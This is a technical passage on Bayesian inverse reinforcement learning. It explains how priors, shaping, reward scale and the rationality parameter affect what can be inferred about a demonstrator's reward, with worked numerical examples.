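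The width of a prior can also be unknown. Suppose a demonstrator faces many separate two-action choices, and the analyst assumes that all the rewards come independently from one Gaussian with unknown variance τ². The difference between the two rewards in each choice then has variance 2τ², so enough choices reveal τ². Their sum has the same variance, so the choices also reveal how widely the sums vary. Florens and Simoni prove similar results for models that describe variation between individuals with a Gaussian process or a Dirichlet process, which are prior distributions over functions and probability distributions, respectively. In these models, the prior identifies a parameter that the likelihood alone does not.

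The demonstrations can't be used to check the independence assumption that makes this possible. Suppose the two rewards in each choice have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the demonstrator likes some of the places where the choices occur and dislikes others. The differences then have variance τ² and the sums have variance 3τ². An analyst who assumed independence would infer that the sums also have variance τ², a third of the true value.

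Florens and Simoni find that in ordinary parametric models, a prior can fully identify φ only if it is degenerate, meaning that it fixes something with certainty. They call such identification artificial. For example, the common convention of setting r2 to 0 makes r1 equal to d by assumption.

### The limit of unlimited demonstrations

As demonstrations accumulate, the posterior of θ narrows around the true value θ₀, and the posterior of φ approaches p(φ | θ₀). *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) derives this large-sample approximation for models with a finite number of identified parameters. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) extends it to cases where the analyst has only conditions on averages instead of a full likelihood. It describes the limit as the prior truncated to the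 identified set, the parameter values consistent with the distribution of the data.

For a whole reward function, the identified set is the equivalence class. For a single quantity, such as the sum, it is the range of values that the quantity takes within the class. Gustafson (2010) likewise finds that the support of the limiting posterior is the identified set, so the posterior eventually rules out everything outside the set and nothing inside it that the prior allowed. According to *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (Liao and Simoni, 2013), the prior continues to make some areas inside the set more likely than others but doesn't affect the set's boundary.

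Jiang adds that combining several data sets amounts to intersecting their identified sets. This is how a second environment helps in IRL. Only rewards in both equivalence classes remain, and the prior then determines the probabilities within that smaller set.

### The contraction theorem for Bayesian IRL

Mandyam and colleagues proved the IRL counterpart of these results, a contraction theorem for their method, KD-BIRL. KD-BIRL replaces the Boltzmann likelihood with one estimated from training tasks, which are demonstrations by other people whose reward functions the analyst already knows. In their medical example, the known rewards come from treatment goals that clinicians wrote in patients' notes, and the analyst wants to infer a new clinician's reward from a few demonstrations.

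To estimate how likely a choice is under a candidate reward R, KD-BIRL compares it with the choices in the training tasks. Training choices count for more if they resemble the choice in question and if their known reward is close to R. A parameter named the bandwidth sets how quickly this weight falls with distance. Besides the condition that the prior gives some probability to rewards predicting nearly the true behaviour, the theorem needs several assumptions:

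- The candidate rewards form a closed and bounded set.
- The number of training choices and the number of new demonstrations both go to infinity.
- The known training rewards sufficiently cover the set of candidates.
- The likelihood and the prior are smooth, and the bandwidths shrink at a suitable rate.

The theorem gives no rate of contraction. Its proof treats each equivalence class as a single point and then applies a standard consistency theorem for identified models, so the result concerns p(θ | D), not p(φ | θ).

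In one of their experiments, the result was stronger than the theorem guarantees. The environment was a 2 × 2 grid with a true reward of 0 in three states and 1 in the fourth. The posterior samples clustered around this exact reward, more tightly than those from Ramachandran and Amir's method. The prior, which was uniform between 0 and 1 in each state, helps to explain this. Adding a constant to every state's reward leaves behaviour unchanged, but here the prior excluded all of these alternatives, because any positive constant would raise the fourth state's reward above 1 and any negative one would lower the other three below 0. If the true reward had been 0.3 in three states and 0.6 in the fourth, the prior would have allowed any constant from −0.3 to 0.4.

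KD-BIRL's estimated likelihood can also differ between equivalent rewards when there are few training tasks. Take the two-action problem with β = 1 and training rewards (1, 0) and (2, 0). The candidates (1, 0) and (2, 1) are equivalent, since both lead the demonstrator to take the first action 73% of the time. But (2, 1) is closer to (2, 0) than to (1, 0), and under (2, 0) the demonstrator takes the first action 88% of the time, so KD-BIRL would predict different behaviour for the two candidates. This error disappears as training rewards fill the space and the bandwidths shrink. With few training tasks, though, a narrow posterior within an equivalence class may come from this error instead of from the demonstrations or the prior.

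Other demonstrators' full rewards could in principle help with φ too, by showing how θ and φ are related. KD-BIRL uses the training tasks only to estimate the likelihood, but Mandyam and colleagues gave a competing method a simple prior based on the training rewards, with the same mean and variance. KD-BIRL generally did better in their simulations of sepsis treatment when demonstrations were scarce. The comparison was based on how well the resulting policies performed, so it doesn't show which prior described the unidentified directions better.

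### Why credible intervals can be too narrow

In ordinary identified problems, 95% credible and confidence intervals agree in large samples. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated data sets, whatever that value is. Moon and Schorfheide show that the two no longer agree under partial identification. Highest-posterior-density credible sets leave out parts of the estimated identified set, while confidence sets extend slightly beyond its edges to allow for errors in estimating them.

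Under the uniform prior, if unlimited choices have shown that d = 1, the posterior for the sum is uniform from −1 to 1, and the central 95% credible interval runs from −0.95 to 0.95. If the true rewards are 0.99 and −0.01, the interval excludes their sum, 0.98, even though that sum explains the behaviour just as well as a sum of 0. Further demonstrations will never correct this. With the Gaussian prior of variance 1 for each reward, the interval runs from about −2.8 to 2.8, although the identified set for the sum is the whole number line.

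These intervals are correct Bayesian calculations. If the rewards of many demonstrators followed the prior, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The intervals that missed would be for demonstrators with unusual rewards, and they might still miss however long the analyst watched. Moon and Schorfheide recommend publishing an estimate of the identified set and information about the conditional prior alongside any credible set.

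### One prior or many

Researchers disagree about what to do with the part of the prior that demonstrations cannot revise. Florens and Simoni recall Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that lack of identification causes no real difficulty for a Bayesian, since a proper prior always leads to a well-defined posterior. Liao and Simoni argue on practical grounds for using such a prior where real information is available, for example from historical data or earlier surveys. Discarding what an analyst knows about the quality of coffee and tea would make the conclusions needlessly vague.

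A second argument is that the demonstrations can affect how the posterior spreads over the identified set, even if they can't affect the set itself. In the Gaussian example, the identified set for the sum is the whole number line whatever d is, but with prior variances 1 and 4 the posterior mean moves with d. Gustafson's *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* examines whether having this distribution as well as the set helps someone make a decision. The answer depends on whether the prior's link between θ and φ reflects something the analyst knows. For example, a variance of 4 helps if tea does vary that much, but misleads if the analyst picked the number to make a sampler run smoothly.

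Giacomini and Kitagawa, building on earlier work by Kitagawa, developed tools for analysts who can't defend a single conditional prior. They keep one prior for θ and combine it with every p(φ | θ) that stays within the identified set. Each combination has its own posterior. The lower probability of a statement about the reward is its smallest probability across these posteriors, and the upper probability is its largest.

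For example, suppose that β = 1, both rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the demonstrator took the first action 80 times out of 100. With a flat prior on d from −2 to 2, the posterior probability that d exceeds 1 is about 95%. Since r1 = d + r2 and r2 is at least −1, r1 is positive whenever d exceeds 1. The lower probability that r1 is positive is therefore about 95%.

| Statement | Uniform conditional prior | Lower probability | Upper probability |
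|---|---|---|---|
| r1 is greater than r2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| r1 is positive | over 99% | 95% | 100% |
| r2 is positive | under 1% | 0% | 5% |
| r1 + r2 is positive | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The first statement concerns only θ, so the choice of conditional prior doesn't affect its probability. The 50% for the last statement comes entirely from the symmetry of the uniform prior. The probabilities for the middle two depend partly on the bound of 1, which is an assumption. Without a bound, the lower and upper probabilities would be 0% and 100% for each of the last three statements.

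Giacomini and Kitagawa also propose a set of posterior means, one for each prior in the class. In this example, the set runs from about 0.4 to 1 for r1 and from −0.6 to 0.6 for the sum. Their robust credible region is an interval that has at least the stated posterior probability under every conditional prior. At the 95% level, this interval runs from about 0 to 1 for r1. They prove that if the true identified set is convex (has no gaps or dents), the set of posterior means converges to it and the robust region has the correct frequentist coverage for it.

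Giacomini and Kitagawa applied the method to a standard model of how monetary policy affects an economy. Researchers often restrict such models only by assuming the signs of certain effects, then add a supposedly uninformative prior for the rest. Giacomini and Kitagawa found that the sign restrictions had little identifying power, so the choice of unrevisable prior largely determined the usual Bayesian results. They suggest reporting the multiple-prior analysis alongside the usual Bayesian one, so that readers can separate the information in the data and the stated restrictions from what the unrevisable prior adds.

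### Inferring the set itself

Another option is to infer the identified set itself and put no prior on φ. The data fully determine the set in the limit, which restores the usual agreement between credible and confidence intervals. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a 2020 survey, describes the common approach of computing a posterior for the identified parameters and then converting it into a credible region for the set.

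Several of the methods reviewed in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* work this way, and they differ mainly in how they represent the set.

*Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) applies the recipe to people who plan ahead, a setting close to IRL. The identified parameters are the choice probabilities, which correspond to the demonstrator's policy in IRL. An analyst finds a set of policies with 95% posterior probability, then collects every parameter value consistent with at least one of them. The resulting set can be wider than necessary, but in the limit it doesn't depend on the shape of the prior. For rewards, the same steps would produce a set of equivalence classes, with no ranking of the rewards inside each class.

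Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, extend this approach to choices that depend on continuous variables, such as price or distance. Earlier methods often binned these variables, which can discard information. Tamer and Walker instead use Gaussian processes to put a flexible prior directly on the choice probabilities, then compute the identified set for each posterior draw. They prove that the posterior for the set concentrates around the true set, so the influence of this prior fades as data accumulate.

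Tamer and Walker's framework includes a check on the model. If no parameter value can produce a given set of choice probabilities, the identified set is empty, and a high posterior probability of an empty set is evidence against the model. This check would need care in IRL when rewards depend only on the state. Most policies fit no such reward exactly, so nearly every posterior draw could give an empty set even if the model were correct. The framework also defines a pseudo-identified set, which would suit state-only rewards better because it contains the parameter values that come closest to fitting and is never empty.

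Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, propose a middle course between a single prior and no prior on φ. They argue that both extremes often misrepresent what a researcher knows, and they use a class of priors that retains some probabilistic belief about the unidentified part. In the café, an analyst might be unsure of the exact prior variances but confident that neither is more than four times the other. With independent Gaussian priors centred on 0, the posterior mean of the sum would then lie between −0.6d and 0.6d.

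## How uncertain is the posterior about potential-based shaping?

The café example had one unidentified direction. A sequential problem has one for each state because, as Cao and colleagues proved, the demonstrator's policy is compatible with any values for the states. If the prior is Gaussian, the posterior in these directions has an exact formula. Suppose the demonstrator is entropy-regularised with a known λ, the analyst has seen enough demonstrations to know the policy π exactly, and each reward R(s, a) has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. All the remaining spread in the posterior then comes from the prior.

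### The posterior once the policy is known

With n states and k actions, the reward function is a column of nk numbers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the rewards that fit the policy in matrix form:

R = λ log π + (E − γP)v.

The vector v holds the n state values. The matrix E copies each state's value to all of its actions, and P holds the transition probabilities, so Pv is the average value of the next state. Changing v moves the reward along the shaping directions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the likelihood as flat along these directions, so maximizing it can't identify a unique reward.

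Every reward function corresponds to exactly one pair (π, v), so a prior on rewards implies a prior on these pairs. For a fixed policy, R is a linear function of v, and the correction factor for changing variables is the same for every v. The density of v is therefore proportional to the prior density of the reward that v produces:

p(v | π) ∝ exp( −‖λ log π + (E − γP)v‖² / 2σ² ),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The exponent is quadratic in v, so this is a Gaussian distribution. Its precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance matrix, is

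(E − γP)ᵀ(E − γP) / σ².

The mean of v minimises the sum of squares, so the posterior mean of the reward is the member of the equivalence class whose squared rewards have the smallest total. The precision matrix contains neither π nor λ, so the demonstrator's behaviour affects the posterior's centre but not its width, which depends only on the environment, the discount factor and σ.

The same precision matrix applies to a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, with the advantages A∗(s, a) in place of λ log π. ValueWalk, a 2024 sampler by Bajgar and colleagues, uses a similar change of variables to sample Q-values instead of rewards. Its correction factor depends on which action is best in each state, but they found that leaving it out made little difference to the samples.

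An independent Gaussian prior with variance σ² on each reward value has the same variance in every direction. Unlimited demonstrations remove all the variance in n(k − 1) directions but leave the prior distribution unchanged in the n shaping directions. The total variance therefore falls from nkσ² to nσ², so each reward value keeps 1/k of its prior variance on average. With four actions, even unlimited demonstrations reduce a typical standard deviation only from σ to σ/2.

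### The two rooms again

Take the cold room and the warm room from the earlier example, with the actions "stay" and "switch", γ = 0.9 and σ = 1. The matrix formula gives four equations:

R(cold, stay) = λ log π(stay | cold) + 0.1 v(cold)

R(warm, stay) = λ log π(stay | warm) + 0.1 v(warm)

R(cold, switch) = λ log π(switch | cold) + v(cold) − 0.9 v(warm)

R(warm, switch) = λ log π(switch | warm) + v(warm) − 0.9 v(cold)

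The precision matrix has 1.82 in both diagonal entries and −1.8 in the other two. Its eigenvalues are 0.02, the precision in the direction where both values rise together (a variance of 50), and 3.62, the precision in the direction where one rises as the other falls (a variance of about 0.28). The variance of each state's value is the average of these two variances, about 25.1, so its standard deviation is about 5.0.

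The standard deviation of the "stay" rewards is a tenth of that, 0.50. For the "switch" rewards it is 0.87. The four variances add up to 2, half of the prior total of 4.

The table below compares the posterior with the two equivalent rewards from the earlier example. With λ = 1, an entropy-regularised person leaves the cold room 67% of the time and stays in the warm room 84% of the time under either reward, so the posterior is the same whichever reward is true.

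| Choice | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold room, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Warm room, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Cold room, switch | 0 | 9 | −0.22 | 0.87 |
| Warm room, switch | 0 | −10 | −0.28 | 0.87 |

The posterior mean is close to reward 1 with 0.25 subtracted from every entry. Under reward 2, entering the warm room gives 9, which is more than ten posterior standard deviations from the mean. Reward 2 looks so improbable only because the prior, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, almost never produces a 9 or a −10. The two rewards have equal likelihoods, so the demonstrations don't favor reward 1, though an analyst could easily take the distance as strong evidence against reward 2. With σ = 10, the posterior mean would be the same, all the standard deviations would be ten times as large, and reward 2 would no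 longer look unusual.

The individual standard deviations also don't show that the two "stay" rewards have a posterior correlation of 0.99. The reward for staying in the warm room exceeds the reward for staying in the cold room by a mean of 1.00, with a standard deviation of only 0.07 and a 95% credible interval of 0.85 to 1.14. The demonstrations don't support this precision, since the difference is 0 under reward 2. Shaping can reduce the difference to 0 only by changing v(warm) − v(cold) by about 10, which requires "switch" rewards with magnitudes of around 9 or 10, and the prior gives these almost no probability.

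The difference v(warm) − v(cold), which also depends on shaping, is much less certain, with a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.74. The posterior probability that the warm room has the higher value is therefore only 84%, although the person plainly tends to go there. Under reward 2, the cold room has the higher value because someone in it has yet to receive the 9 for entering the warm room.

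### Why the values become so uncertain

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state. At γ = 0.9, an uncertainty of 0.5 in c becomes an uncertainty of 5 in the values.

The demonstrations can't reduce the uncertainty about the level, which is the average of the four rewards. Its standard deviation is 1/√4 = 0.5 before the demonstrations and remains 0.5 afterwards, because adding a constant to every reward is a form of shaping. Its posterior mean is also 0 whatever the person does, so the analysis assigns the same expected level to someone who enjoys being in the house and someone who is miserable there.

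| γ | State value | Difference between the two values | "Stay" reward | "Switch" reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

All the entries are posterior standard deviations with σ = 1. As γ approaches 1, the uncertainty about each value grows without limit, while the uncertainty about the rewards and the difference between the values hardly changes. Multiplying the values by 1 − γ converts them to an average reward per step, which has a standard deviation of 0.55 in the first row and about 0.5 in the others.

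In larger problems the level is less uncertain under this prior, because the average of more independent rewards varies less. With 100 states and 4 actions, the average reward has a standard deviation of 0.05. At γ = 0.99, shifting every reward by 0.05 still changes every value by 5.

Since the values mostly rise and fall together, separate error bars for each value describe the posterior poorly. In their later paper on Q-based variational inference, Bajgar and colleagues model the covariances between Q-values explicitly for this reason, noting that constant shifts in the Q-values leave the likelihood unchanged. Their earlier ValueWalk experiments included a related case, a 3 × 3 grid in which the demonstrator always headed for a final square that ended the episode. Some samples gave that square a negative reward, but only together with negative rewards elsewhere, since a demonstrator may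 head for the exit because they dislike everywhere else rather than because they like the exit.

### What other priors select

Now suppose the person gets a reward of 1 for every step that begins in the warm room, whether they then stay or switch. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, they choose the warm room for the next step 71% of the time, whichever room they are in. Five priors lead to five different estimates of the reward from this behaviour. The table shows the most probable reward under the Laplace prior and the posterior mean under the others.

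| Choice | Independent Gaussian | Independent Laplace | Gaussian, correlated within a room | Gaussian, state-only | Uniform over values and advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold room, stay | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.24 |
| Warm room, stay | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| Cold room, switch | 0.02 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.50 | −0.34 |
| Warm room, switch | −0.02 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.50 | −1.24 |

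All five columns belong to the same equivalence class. In the first two, the person likes staying in the warm room, dislikes staying in the cold one and is more or less indifferent to moving. The third column uses a correlation of 0.9 between the two rewards in each room to express a belief that people care mostly about where they are. Under that prior and the state-only prior, the warm room itself explains the behaviour. In the last column, the person appears to care about heading for the warm room, wherever they start.

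The Laplace prior favours sparse rewards, those with many zeros, because the most probable reward in the class is the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the demonstrator is optimal and the analyst knows the whole policy, an older algorithm by Ng and Russell is equivalent to using this prior and reporting the most probable reward. The older algorithm's tie-breaking rule therefore amounts to a prior belief about rewards.

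Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use the same freedom on purpose. They search a shaping class for the reward that is easiest to read, using either a sparsity penalty, which corresponds to a Laplace prior, or a smoothness penalty, which favours similar rewards at consecutive steps. In one test on a 10 × 10 grid, they disguised a reward of 1 at a goal square by shaping it with the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance or random numbers. Minimising either penalty recovered something close to the original. If one of the disguised versions had been the true reward, the method would have returned the same simple answer. The answer therefore shows that the class contains a simple reward, but it is not evidence that the demonstrator's reward was unshaped.

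A failed search is more informative. When Jenner and Gleave applied the method to rewards that standard algorithms had learned from simulated data, much of the noise remained. Because shaping couldn't remove it, they concluded that the algorithms had learned something other than a shaped copy of the true reward.

The state-only prior goes further than the others and excludes most shaping. In the two rooms, it leaves only an additive constant undetermined, because the person can always choose either room next. The difference between the warm and cold rewards is exactly 1, but each reward has a standard deviation of 0.71 because the constant is unknown. Unlike a preference for sparsity, this restriction can conflict with the data. Under a state-only reward, the person would favour the warm room equally strongly from both rooms. Someone with reward 1 chooses it 67% of the time from the cold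 room and 84% from the warm room, so no state-only reward fits.

The last column comes from Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They object to the uniform prior on a box, which many analysts consider uninformative, because it makes some policies more probable than others before any demonstrations are observed. They propose a prior that is uniform over all rewards whose optimal values and advantages stay within chosen bounds. This prior gives equal weight to every policy that has no very rare actions. For any policy, v is then uniform between −C and C, where C is the bound on the values. Its mean is 0, and the posterior mean of the reward is λ log π.

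This prior treats policies evenly, but it is far from neutral about shaping. A mean of v = 0 is the reward of a demonstrator for whom the future makes no difference, which Cao and colleagues observe is a tacit assumption of many maximum-entropy IRL methods. The prior is also very wide. Lazzati and Metelli calculate how large C must be for the set to include every reward function with entries between −1 and 1, and in the two rooms C must be about 27. The "switch" rewards then have a posterior standard deviation of about 21, compared with 0.87 under the independent Gaussian prior. Lazzati and Metelli use their prior as a mathematical device for choosing a policy in a new environment, not as a description of real demonstrators.

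If rewards can change over time, a problem with T steps has T separate value functions, and the analyst has to choose among even more rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers generally have no agreed way to choose among the rewards consistent with the demonstrations. They consider two preferences for time-varying rewards: the reward should change as few times as possible, or it should combine as few features as possible. For the first, they prove that an efficient algorithm finds a reward that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes. It is still an assumption that the demonstrator's reward really changed that rarely.

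### Demonstrators with more to hide

The Gaussian formula holds only if shaping is the only ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this condition can fail if the demonstrator faces a binding constraint. Their example has one state, two actions with rewards 0 and 2, and a safety rule that allows the second action at most 75% of the time. An entropy-regularised demonstrator with λ = 1 would choose the second action 88% of the time without the rule, so with the rule they choose it exactly 75% of the time, as they would if its reward were 3 or 30.

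An analyst who knows about the rule learns only that the second reward exceeds the first by at least log 3, or about 1.1. Under independent Gaussian priors, the posterior for the difference is the prior with everything below log 3 cut off. With unlimited data, an analyst who doesn't know about the rule would become certain that the difference is log 3, when it is actually 2.

Other forms of regularisation can have a similar effect without any rule. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which a penalty on the squares of the choice probabilities, instead of an entropy bonus, discourages the demonstrator from extreme probabilities. The demonstrator stops taking the worse action completely, and lowering that action's reward further, by any amount, would not change the behaviour.

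### Dropping the normalizing term

These calculations also require a likelihood that is exactly flat along the shaping directions, which it is only if it keeps its denominator. Ramachandran and Amir drop the denominator in their proof that their sampler mixes quickly. The proof treats βE as the whole log-likelihood, where E is the sum of the Q-values of the observed choices. They explain that a sampler needs only the ratio of the densities at two points, so constants such as p(D) cancel. The likelihood's denominator does not cancel, because it depends on the reward.

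Adding c to every reward raises every Q-value by c/(1 − γ), so with N observed choices it multiplies exp(βE) by exp(βNc/(1 − γ)). The log of this factor is proportional to N, so each observation adds the same amount of support for a higher reward level, even though the level has no effect on behaviour.

In the two-room example with β = 1, the average of the four rewards has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Without the denominator, its posterior mean would be 2.5N. A single choice would move it by five prior standard deviations, and a hundred choices would move it to 250. The standard deviation would stay at 0.5, so the analyst could not detect the error from the posterior's width.

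A uniform prior on a box prevents such large values but produces false precision. The rewards would rise together until the highest one came close to the upper bound. With the differences between the rewards held fixed, the level would have a standard deviation of only about 0.001 after a hundred choices.

The same error affects shaping that differs between states. If a potential raises the Q-values in the warm room by δ, every choice observed there adds βδ to the incorrect log-likelihood. The analysis would therefore assign high values to states simply because the demonstrator visits them often.

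The full likelihood, as Choi and Kim write it, avoids the problem because each observed choice has its own denominator. If shaping adds δ to every Q-value in a state, it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(βδ), so the probability stays the same.

The conclusion of the 2007 proof still holds after the error is corrected. The theorem assumes that the bound on rewards shrinks as the problem grows, which keeps the Q-values small. The correct log-likelihood therefore varies little across the box, and the same argument works with larger constants. The experiments may not have contained the error. The posterior samples in the 16-state test resembled the rewards that had produced the behaviour, which would be surprising if the sampler had been pushing every reward upwards.

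A subtler version of the error can arise when a method compares the demonstrator's return with the optimal value. Choi and Kim show that one of Ng and Russell's algorithms is equivalent to using a likelihood based on the difference between them, return minus optimal value. Adding a constant c to every reward should leave this difference unchanged. But if the return comes from trajectories of H steps and the optimal value is computed over an infinite horizon, adding c lowers the difference by cγᴴ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and 50-step trajectories, raising every reward by 0.1 lowers it by about 6. Lower rewards would then have a higher likelihood only because the recordings stopped early.

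### Where a baseline can come from

Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds a similar limit. He considers an agent that follows Bayes' rule exactly when it revises its default action probabilities in response to a signal, and asks what rewards would explain the revision. The revision determines how much the signal favours one action over another in a given context, but not the absolute rewards, because adding the same number to every reward in a context and to that context's value leaves the revision unchanged. The number can differ between contexts, just as v can differ between states.

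Ortega concludes that absolute rewards require a baseline convention from outside the updates. He also derives a consistency condition for agents whose values depend only on what they know, not on the order in which they learned it. The condition relates the rewards for different orders of learning, but it uses only the difference between each reward and the value of its context. Adding the same number to the reward and the context's value leaves that difference unchanged, so the baseline can't be recovered from the updates even when the agent is consistent.

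## How uncertain is the posterior about the scale of the reward?

Unlike shaping, rescaling a reward changes the difference in value between the best action in each state and the alternatives. Only the demonstrator's mistakes give evidence about the size of that difference. Someone who often takes the worse of two actions presumably loses little by doing so. To learn the scale, an analyst therefore needs a demonstrator who makes mistakes, a record long enough to contain some, and separate knowledge of how error-prone the demonstrator is.

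### Demonstrators with and without mistakes

An optimal demonstrator never makes mistakes, so their choices carry no information about scale. In the problem with one state and two actions, let the two rewards have independent Gaussian priors of variance 1. The first choice shows that the difference d = r1 − r2 is positive, and later choices add no information. The posterior for d is therefore the positive half of its prior, with a mean of 1.1 and a 95% credible interval from 0.04 to 3.2.

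In a larger problem, the posterior for the scale can be narrow even though the demonstrations still provide no evidence about it. The reward function can be treated as a vector with one entry per reward value, whose length is the scale of the reward. An optimal demonstrator's choices depend only on the vector's direction. Under independent zero-mean Gaussian priors with equal variances, direction and length are independent, so the posterior for the length is exactly the prior. With 100 states, 4 actions and a prior standard deviation of 1, that prior is very narrow, because the sum of the squares of 400 independent values varies little relative to its size. The length is about 20, with a 95% interval from 18.6 to 21.4. An analyst could therefore report the overall size of the reward to within 7%, with all of that precision coming from the prior. Treating the prior standard deviation as unknown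 would remove the false precision, but the demonstrations could not narrow down that standard deviation.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with known β reveals the scale, because the frequency of their mistakes determines d. How many choices this takes depends heavily on d, as the table shows for β = 1.

| Gap d | Chance of a mistake | Average number of choices per mistake | Choices needed for a standard error of 10% of d |
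|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 4 | 510 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 21 | 250 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 400 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 | 22,000 |

Large gaps in reward are hard to measure directly, but a model that links different choices can estimate them from small ones. Suppose a driver's reward is a fixed amount w for each minute saved. When routes differ by one minute, the driver makes enough mistakes for us to estimate w, and a ten-minute difference is then worth 10w. The 10w figure depends on the assumption that every minute counts equally.

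The inferred scale also depends on the form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Consider a demonstrator who takes the worse action 10% of the time, however much better the other action is. An analyst who assumes β = 1 would conclude that the difference in value between the actions, d, is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in every two-action choice. Ramachandran and Amir rule out this type of demonstrator, known as epsilon-greedy, by assuming that the demonstrator isn't exploring.

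### Unknown β

If the analyst doesn't know β, the choices identify only the product of β and the reward. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) note in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that a highly rational agent playing for low stakes and a highly irrational one playing for high stakes explain the same choices equally well. They study two-player zero-sum games and use a temperature τ that corresponds to 1/β.

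To get a single answer, Virk and colleagues assume that the reward weight vector has a known length. They show that if the assumed length is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights are still right. In their simulated game, the true length was 5 and the true temperature was 2, so assuming a length of 1 would give a temperature of about 0.4. The error in the direction of the weights stayed low when they varied the assumed length from a tenth to ten times the true value.

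Some useful quantities don't depend on the scale. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, discusses one example, the value of time, which is the amount a traveller would pay to save a minute. It is the ratio of the weight on time to the weight on cost, so multiplying both weights by the same constant doesn't change it. The review adds that the weights can be interpreted this way only if time and cost are unrelated to the unobserved influences on the choice.

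When the analyst estimates β along with the reward, the uncertainty about the reward's scale depends on the prior on β. Suppose the analyst knows from unlimited choices that βd = 4, and has independent log-normal priors for β and d, each with median 1 and a 95% range from about 1/7 to 7. The posterior median of d is then 2, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 8. If the analyst instead assumes that β is within about 20% of 1, the interval for d shrinks to between 3.2 and 4.8. The choices are the same in both analyses, so the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption about β. Learning more about β requires other evidence, such as choices between options whose rewards the analyst already knows.

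### A wrong value of β

Most analyses fix β at a convenient value. If that value is wrong, the estimated reward differences have the wrong scale, because they equal the true differences multiplied by the true β and divided by the assumed β. Suppose the true difference d is 1 and the true β is 2, so the demonstrator takes the better action 88% of the time. After 10,000 choices, an analyst who assumes β = 1 and a flat prior would report a 95% interval for d of about 1.94 to 2.06. More data would narrow the interval but leave it centred on 2.

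The same happens in the two-room example, where λ affects the posterior means but not the standard deviations. An analyst who assumes λ = 2 when it is really 1 would double every posterior mean without changing the standard deviations. The interval for how much better it is to stay in the warm room than in the cold one would run from 1.85 to 2.14 instead of 0.85 to 1.14. If the true reward is 1 for each step the person stays in the warm room, the true difference is 1, which is outside the analyst's interval.

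This error is harmless for many purposes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, a Boltzmann analysis with the wrong β still ranks all policies in the correct order, and that the same holds for the weight on entropy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares this error with others, using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. A wrong β gives a distance of 0, but even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can give a distance of about 0.5, meaning the two rewards are nearly unrelated. However, the distance is computed after removing shaping and then rescaling both rewards to the same length, so an error in scale does not affect it.

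Scale matters when an analyst compares people. Suppose two customers would gain equally from the last cup of coffee, but one chooses more carefully. If the analyst assumes the same β for both, the careful customer will appear to want the coffee more. Giving the coffee to whoever appears to want it more would then favor the customer who chooses more carefully, even though both would gain equally.

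The guarantee about ranking also requires that β be the same in every state. Suppose a person has β = 2 in the morning and β = 1 when tired at night, and the better action leads by 1 at both times. An analyst who assumes β = 1 throughout would infer a lead of 2 in the morning and 1 at night. This error changes the relative sizes of the rewards, so it can put policies in the wrong order. The analyst would still identify the best action in each state. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that a Boltzmann analysis finds the right optimal policies, given unlimited data, whenever the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

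With β fixed, a bound on rewards can also prevent the model from fitting the demonstrations. If β = 1 and both rewards must lie between −1 and 1, then d is at most 2 and the model cannot give the better action a probability above about 88%. If the demonstrator took that action 990 times out of 1,000, the best-fitting difference would be 4.6 without the bound. With the bound and the uniform prior, the posterior for d would concentrate just below 2, with a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of about 0.01. Ramachandran and Amir call the small bound in their 2007 sampling theorem harmless because the analyst can rescale the rewards afterwards, but when β is fixed, a smaller bound also limits which behaviour the model can fit.

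### A record with no mistakes

Even with a known and correct β, a short record may contain no mistakes. If the demonstrator takes the better of two actions n times out of n, the likelihood is

(1 + exp(−βd))⁻ⁿ.

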